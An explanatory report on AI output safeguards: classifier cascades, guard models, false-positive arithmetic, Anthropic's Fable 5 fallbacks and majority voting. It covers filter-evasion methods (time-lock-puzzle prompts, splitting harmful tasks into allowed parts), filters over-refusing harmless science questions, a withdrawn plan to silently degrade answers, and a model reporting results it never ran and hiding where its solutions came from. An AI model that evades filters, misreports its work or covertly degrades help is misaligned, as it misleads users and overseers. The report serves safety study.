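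Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

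| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Refusals on real traffic | Attempts by testers | High-risk findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

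Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. The first is the increase in the refusal rate, in percentage points, over an unguarded model on 5,000 conversations. In the newer comparison, separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system's 0.05% is about a third lower. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-classifier cascade, but its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

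Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours, and no attack got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is encouraging, but one finding is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the final system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, testers would make 3.7 such findings on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

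The software around a filter can also fail. During the 2025 tests, a bug let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

### Filters that any developer can run

A probe needs access to the model's activations, and developers who use a model through another company's online service normally don't have that access. Anthropic doesn't offer its classifiers as a separate product either. But several companies publish filters that anyone can download and run.

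Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter fine-tuned version of Llama 4 Scout, according to *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents. Google's ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists both families as unable to accept user-defined risk categories.

The filter described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) is a model that takes a developer's written policy and the text to check each time it runs, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, test it and revise it without training a model. The filter comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. TechInformed, citing the filter's documentation, reports that the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

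OpenAI's own test counted an answer as correct only if the model judged a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. Its own products use a cascade too, in which small classifiers pick out relevant content in fields such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews it. This kind of reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

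Such filters have had mixed results in independent tests. Waibl and colleagues ran each filter on 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. Three systems caught the most harmful prompts, with no statistically significant difference between them. Llama Guard 4 and the small ShieldGemma were also tested but were not among the three.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
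|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), in strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), a general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral), a general model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |

The costs are for checking one prompt at a time. Checking prompts in batches lowers Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.004 per thousand prompts, so filtering can be very cheap for a developer with enough traffic.

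Qwen3Guard's true false-positive rate may be higher than the measured 0.0%. By the rule of three from the previous section, a filter that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1%, 20 times Anthropic's 0.05%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The detection rates may not hold for other prompts either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that its training data included the public prompts or similar ones. Another possible explanation is that the new prompts were harder, since many of them presented harmful requests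 as research or business tasks. The gap for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was only 6.5 percentage points.

The Llama Guard models in Young's test, all older than version 4, passed 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones. A developer choosing a filter should therefore test it on prompts from their own service, at the threshold they plan to use.

### Why most flags are false

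If harmful exchanges are rare, most of the exchanges that even an accurate filter flags will be harmless. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones will flag 950 and miss 50. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, it will add about 5,000 false flags. Only 950 of the roughly 5,950 flags, or 16%, will be correct.

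In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is this small, the share of correct flags depends heavily on *f*. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would raise it only from 16% to 17%. The table keeps detection at 95% and varies the false-positive rate.

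| Harmless exchanges flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 950 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 950 | 0.9% |

A developer who closed an account after one flag would punish an innocent user about five times in six. Refusing only the flagged request would do less damage, as would passing it to another model, which is the fallback Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5. People could review the flags, but one reviewer would need about 200 hours to check all 5,950 at two minutes each.

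A cascade helps because a larger share of the exchanges the second stage checks are harmful. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of the ten million exchanges, including nearly all of the harmful ones, the second stage receives about 1 harmful exchange in 550 instead of 1 in 10,000. With the same false-positive rate, a much larger share of its flags would be correct. But its false-positive rate will be higher on this traffic, because the harmless exchanges that reach it already looked suspicious.

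### Blocking an answer and drawing another

When a filter flags an answer, the system can discard it and draw a new sample instead of refusing. This works well on random failures. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a prompt on 10% of runs, and the filter misses 5% of bad answers and never flags a good one. On the first try, the user gets a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 0.5% of the time. In the other 9.5% of cases, the filter blocks the answer and the model tries again, usually successfully. With up to five tries, the user gets a bad answer about 0.55% of the time and almost never gets a refusal.

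If the model fails on every run of a prompt, each try only gives the filter another chance to miss a bad answer. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad answer gets through in five tries is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

With 14 tries it passes 50%. Without a limit, a bad answer is certain to get through eventually.

| Per-prompt failure rate | Bad answer shown, one try | No answer, one try | Bad answer shown, up to five tries | No answer after five tries |
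|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.05% | almost never |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.55% | almost never |
| 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 23% | 77% |

Retries therefore need a cap, and a low one causes few refusals when the model usually answers well. With a cap of two tries, a prompt that fails 10% of the time ends in a refusal less than 1% of the time. For a prompt that always fails, the cap lowers the chance of showing a bad answer from 23% to just under 10%. Several blocks in a row also suggest that the failure is systematic, so the developer should log the prompt and investigate.

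The 23% figure applies only if the filter's misses are independent, which is probably too pessimistic an assumption for most prompts. Bad answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a filter that recognises one will probably recognise the next. At the other extreme, the filter might catch every bad answer to 95% of the always-failing prompts and miss every bad answer to the other 5%. The chance of a bad answer getting through would then be 5%, however many tries the system made. Real filters probably fall in between.

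Retrying also has practical drawbacks. A system that shows answers as the model writes them must either hold each answer back until the check is complete or replace text the user has already read. Each retry takes more computation. Retrying doesn't help if an input filter blocked the prompt, because the prompt will get the same score again.

A limit on automatic retries doesn't stop users from sending the same request again. If a prompt always produces a bad answer and the filter's misses are independent, a user who sends it 20 times, with one try per request, has a 64% chance of getting a bad answer past the filter. To prevent this, the system has to count blocked answers across a user's repeated requests as well as within each request.

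## What does a filter miss, and whom does it block by mistake?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model to date as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5, for the public. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable runs behind classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality, and someone planning harm gets only the weaker model's help.

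What happens after a request is flagged depends on how people reach the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's safety tests. In the web, desktop and phone apps, another model automatically answers instead, and a notice names that model. Software that calls Fable through Anthropic's programming interface gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. The same harmless question about enzymes could therefore get an answer from Opus in the app and a refusal in a hospital's own software.

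Anthropic explains in its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### Harmless questions that set off the filter

The day after Fable launched, a reporter asked it "What is protein?" and the system downgraded the request to Opus, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions,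 Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from programmers, including one about editing a security architect's résumé and one about laboratory management software. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The figure of 5% of sessions is an average over all users, so the rate for some groups could be much higher. Suppose people who work in biology or computer security account for 4% of sessions, and the filter flags all of their sessions and no others. The overall rate would be 4%, within Anthropic's estimate, but these users would never complete a session on Fable alone. The figure also includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If each request had a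 0.25% chance of being flagged, a session of 20 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

Most of these mistakes are systematic, so a user who is wrongly blocked rarely gets through by sending the same prompt again and has to reword it. Attackers reword their prompts too, so a filter that is easy to get past this way is weak against them.

Better training can't remove all of these mistakes, because some legitimate research involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same prompt, and a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic deliberately blocks such *dual-use* requests. It uses the term "false positive" only for requests it didn't intend to block, but a virologist doing harmless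 work would certainly consider these blocks false positives too. Anthropic handles this by vetting these users and then relaxing the filter for them.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The original system card described another safeguard, aimed at people using Fable to develop advanced language models. It covered work such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a model across many machines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The safeguard would make Fable's answers less useful without telling the user, rather than hand the requests to Opus. It could do this by altering the prompt, for example, or by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.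 It said it was worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Other critics pointed out that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. A tester who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was weak at the task, had produced an unlucky sample or had deliberately been made to give a worse one. A student flagged by mistake would not be told, so they could not appeal.

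Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, and the system card of 11 June describes a visible fallback to Opus for these requests too. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company apologised and called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff". It said it had chosen that version because it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, it said, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

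The reasoning holds up, because a visible fallback lets an attacker see which wordings fail. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of slipping past, the developer has to cut that chance to about 0.26% to keep the overall chance at 5% for an attacker who tries 20 wordings. With the same classifier, the developer has to lower the threshold, which flags more harmless requests. If the interference is invisible, the attacker has to test every answer, and testing advice about how to train a large model could take an expensive training run.

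But openness probably had only a small downside in this case. Even if the visible version flagged three times as many requests, it would affect less than 0.1% of traffic. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking Anthropic's claim of few false positives, since the people affected wouldn't know they had been. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, to stop others using Fable to develop frontier models, but he calls the original policy a serious mistake.

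### Did the false positives go down?

AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time, then brought it back with stricter filters for coding and security requests, which could also catch ordinary debugging.

Anthropic later loosened its classifiers. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic claimed the classifiers on that model, released in July, would trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind Fable's biology classifier, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology fallbacks to another model fell by about 85%. Fable now handles most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, while those about virology,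 toxicology and molecular design still go to another model.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios reports that some users had roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms that it blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic chose the wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

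These percentages all come from Anthropic and measure how much less often the filter acts, not what share of its flags are mistaken. Some of the drop comes from a change of policy rather than better detection, since Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Still, the filter seems to have improved. In an automated test in which an attacking model could see each block, go back and try another approach, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. That level of security therefore didn't require as many false positives as there were at launch.

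### Two models under one name

A fallback can reduce harm and still make a service less consistent. Suppose Fable gets a certain kind of medical question wrong 2% of the time and Opus gets it wrong 10% of the time. Two nurses ask the same question in different words. One wording scores just below the filter's threshold and goes to Fable, while the other scores just above it and goes to Opus. The second nurse is five times as likely to get a wrong answer.

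The switch can also vary between runs of one prompt. Fable's biology classifiers look for harmful output as well as for dangerous requests, so whether they trigger may depend on what Fable happened to write. If *r* is the share of runs that fall back, then

failure rate = (1 − *r*) × Fable's rate + *r* × Opus's rate

When *r* is 30%, the nurse's question fails 4.4% of the time, and the answers switch between two models that differ in knowledge and style. With a notice, the user at least knows why two answers differ.

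Anthropic measured the effect on behaviour by having AI investigators run about 720 test sessions with Fable 5.1, with all its classifiers and fallbacks on. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology or AI development went to Opus 5, so the product used three models. The fallbacks caused minor regressions on several measures of alignment, because a conversation that falls back continues with a less aligned model. That model is also less able to help with anything dangerous, so the fallbacks may well reduce serious harm overall. In an earlier test of attempts to misuse Fable 5, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, and the combined system still appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone.

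Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, but it ran Fable with fallback to Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The score therefore measures the two models together, and a user whose questions never trigger the filter may get better performance than the score reflects.

### Faults with nothing harmful in the text

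A misuse filter learns from examples of what its developer wants to block. Instructions for making a nerve agent resemble those examples, but a wrong dose, undeserved praise or a flaw in a program looks like good text of the same kind. For example, login code that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query could let an attacker read the whole database. Because the code looks like ordinary programming, a cybersecurity classifier trained to allow ordinary programming will probably let it through.

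If 5% of a model's answers were wrong, and a checker caught half of them while mistakenly flagging 1% of the correct ones, about 72% of its flags would be correct. Rarity is therefore not the obstacle it was with weapons. Catching half is hard, though, because a checker needs either the right answer or some way to test the model's answer, and a small classifier usually contains less knowledge than the model it guards.

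Sometimes the evidence a filter needs is outside the text. Anthropic describes a session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that, in its runs, the second version won decisively, but the model had no tool for running code. The same sentence would have been true in a session with such a tool, so a filter would need information about what the model had done. In another test, researchers gave the model programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The code may work in such cases, and the fault is that the model didn't say where it came from.

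Flattery is hard for a filter to catch because it may show only when somebody compares answers to different users, as Pres and colleagues observed. Anthropic doesn't rely on the misuse filter for these faults. For the Fable 5 system card, AI investigators carried out about 2,900 investigations of the unfiltered model and scored it for excessive praise, important omissions and false claims to have finished a task. Tests like these estimate how often a model misbehaves, but they can't stop a bad answer from reaching a user.

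Attackers can exploit the same weakness by dividing a harmful task into harmless parts. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but it reported 11 partial successes. In ten of them, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows.

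### What mathematics says about the limits

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can work, however well its developer trains it. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters and relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The standard one is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

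where *n* is the product of two secret primes and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Anyone who knows them has a shortcut. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large *t*.

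An attacker can encrypt a harmful instruction with the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hide the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in a harmless-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker uses a program that writes harmless prompts by choosing words partly at random, but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. Because this data looks random, the prompt looks like any other the program might write. The model recovers the data from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

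Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters or concern outputs. Theorists usually call a program efficient if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

| What the filter reads | How much the filter may compute | What the proof assumes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Finds and solves hidden puzzles |
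| Prompts | Any polynomial time | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | Publishes a key that attackers use |
| Prompts and answers | Polynomial time, even more than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Writes answers whose harm is hidden |

Most cryptographers would accept the assumptions about encryption, but the assumptions about the models are more doubtful. The theorems show that such models can exist, not that Claude or any other deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they construct is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Testers have used a much cruder version of the same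 idea against Anthropic's filters, with split requests and disguised answers.

The theorem about answers applies only when a filter can't recognise the harm by reading the answer. Its proof also relies on an artificial case, in which an answer counts as harmful if it contains a particular kind of hidden puzzle. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in a plain recipe for a bomb. Their realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The theorem probably matters most for cases like this, which are more like the flawed login code than a weapons recipe.

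The main theorem covers only prompt filters that are weaker than the model and can't see inside it. Ball and colleagues consider the first condition natural, because nobody would need the untrusted model if they had a trustworthy filter that was just as capable. The second condition doesn't hold for the probe that screens Fable 5.1's traffic for cyberattacks. It reads the model's activations, so it can use work the model has already done, including any decoding of a hidden instruction. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a probe, though the probe might not recognise what the model had decoded.

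An imperfect filter can still be useful. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

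## When does a majority vote over many samples help?

A majority vote helps when the good answer is more common than any bad one and, unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise bad answers. The system draws the samples at a temperature above 0, compares only their final answers and returns the most common one. This works best when a program can easily compare the answers, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

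The method is also called *self-consistency*, after Wang, Wei and colleagues' *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The paper had models write out their reasoning before answering, and compared a single answer at temperature 0 with a vote over up to 40 samples. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, 40 votes raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The intuition, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

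A majority vote can fix some errors that a model makes every time at temperature 0, because the most common answer across samples can differ from the answer at temperature 0. Suppose a model can start a solution in four ways. The most likely start has a probability of 40% and leads to a wrong answer. The other three have a probability of 20% each and lead to the right answer. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely start and is always wrong. At temperature 1, it is right 60% of the time, so a large vote will almost always be right.

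### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability *p* on each run. For an odd number *n* of independent samples, the chance that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. With five samples, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are. If *p* is 70%, those chances are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. If *p* is 40%, they add up to only 32%.

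| Right on a single run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. A majority vote over three samples cuts its failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and a vote over five cuts it to about 1 in 100,000, even if all its bad answers are identical. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts, so its failure rate stays at 1 in 100 after voting. Both models have the same benchmark average, so that average can't show how much a vote will help.

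A majority vote needs many samples when the top two answers are nearly tied. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews research that found the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their vote shares. A split of 55 to 45 has a quarter of the gap of a split of 70 to 30, so it takes about 16 times as many samples to identify the leading answer equally reliably.

With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other. If a model gives the right answer on 30% of runs and each of seven wrong answers on 10%, then over 40 runs the right answer would get 12 votes on average and each wrong answer would get four. If the wrong runs all gave the same answer, the right answer would lose.

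### Averaging, voting and bias

Hägele and colleagues tested whether averaging samples makes o4-mini more consistent. They drew 320 samples for each GPQA question and divided them into ten non-overlapping groups of up to 32. In each sample the model gave a probability for every option. The researchers averaged these probabilities within each group and measured how much the ten averages varied. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias did not change. If a question had a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.16, averaging 32 samples would cut the variance to 0.005, and variance would make up 5% of the error instead of 62%.

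The experiment confirms the theory for averages, but a vote behaves differently because it has to pick one answer. Suppose a model is right on 40% of runs of a two-option question. A single answer has a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24. A majority vote over 25 samples makes the answer more consistent, reducing the variance to 0.13, but it raises the squared bias to 0.72, so the failure rate rises from 60% to 85%.

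The same applies to harmful requests, if the vote is between refusing and complying. With a majority vote over five runs, a model that complies on 5% of runs will comply about 0.1% of the time, but one that complies on 60% of runs will comply 68% of the time. A vote would not help with the prompts in Larsen's tests that seemed to get a harmful answer at least half the time.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

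Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, ran GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy often rose with the first few votes and then fell. More votes help on easy questions, where the right answer is the model's most likely one, and hurt on hard questions, where some wrong answer is more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, by contrast, lists steadily rising accuracy as a property of majority voting.

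For example, suppose that 60% of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, and that each has two possible answers. Suppose also that the model is right on 85% of runs of each easy question and 40% of runs of each hard one.

| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 66% |
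| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The easy questions gain quickly and soon have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. If α is the share of easy questions, *p*₁ the success rate on them and *p*₂ the rate on hard ones, Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes is

*K*\* = 2 ln[α(2*p*₁ − 1) ÷ ((1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂))] ÷ ln[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

In the example, the formula for the peak correctly gives 5.2, which rounds to five. The paper's theorem on which mixtures peak in this way contains a slip, because its stated conditions imply that accuracy in this example never falls.

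One of the four sets, AVERITEC, has 500 claims to check against evidence. GPT-3.5 judged one claim correctly on 67% of runs, so adding votes made the majority verdict reliable. On another claim, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost always wrong. Asking the model to remove answers it considered incorrect before the vote didn't prevent these reversals.

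In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A majority vote over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Average accuracy can rise even though accuracy falls on many questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model gets three questions right on 10%, 10% and 60% of runs, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With unlimited votes, its accuracy would be 0%, 0% and 100%. It does worse on two of the three questions, but its average rises from 27% to 33%. Counting the questions that get worse therefore exaggerates the harm, since a model that was right one time in ten was little use on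 that question anyway. But some losses were large. With Qwen, accuracy on the worst question fell by 47 percentage points.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the most that small models could gain from voting only where it helps. A perfect selector, deciding for each prompt whether to take a vote over five samples, would reach 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. But such a selector has to know the right answers. Bahuguna tried two practical substitutes, agreement among the first few samples and the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Neither gave a meaningful improvement over always voting.

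### How much do stronger models gain?

The models in those tests were small or old. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) ran eight reasoning models five times on each of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test.

| Model | First answer right | Vote of 5 right | Same answer on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
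| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% |

A majority vote over five runs corrected 18 of the 28 wrong answers GPT-5 gave on its first run and did not replace any correct answers with wrong ones. Ku considers the strongest models' gains from voting too small to matter and says their wrong answers usually recur on all five runs, but this understates the benefit for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the same questions in a separate single run, so the first of the five runs may have been unlucky and the usual gain smaller.

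*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) treats voting as poor value for modern models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one. Three samples removed three-fifths of the errors and 15 removed four-fifths, so a developer trying to eliminate rare failures might well pay for three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, for about 20 times the cost.

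Taking more samples did not always help newer models either. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), GPT-5.2 gained 12% with five votes but only 8% with 20, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7% with either number. This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues describe. But the 12% gain was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.031), which suggests the test was small. The differences may therefore be partly chance.

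Reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways, as Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. One is that it makes wrong answers more likely to match, and matching errors are harder to outvote. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a question gets four wrong answers, three of them identical, then three of the six possible pairs match and the chance is 50%. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

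But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a majority vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors of both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Votes that gave more weight to samples in which the model seemed confident didn't beat the plain vote in any of 280 comparisons, once Althoubi had corrected for the number of tests.

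Strong agreement doesn't prove an answer right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people on a graduate course, with 50 samples per question in each run. When at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A few of the official answers may be wrong, and the participants didn't record which version of the model they used. In a smaller rerun with a known version, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often than those of a smaller model in the same family, but were no more accurate. Larger models won't necessarily solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated in every sample stayed as common or became more common as models grew.

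### Voting over rewordings

Repeating a prompt can't fix a failure that the prompt's wording causes every time. The system can instead write several versions of the question, ask each one once and vote on the answers. Suppose a model always answers correctly on 80% of the possible wordings of a question and never on the rest. A user who chooses a bad wording gets a wrong answer however many times the system repeats it. If the system instead uses five randomly chosen rewordings, each has an independent 80% chance of working, so the formula above gives a 94% chance that the vote is right.

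Rewording can also do harm. If the model is right on only 40% of wordings, a vote over five of them is right 32% of the time, even for a user whose own wording would have worked. The rewordings must also keep the original meaning, and they may not if the model writes them itself.

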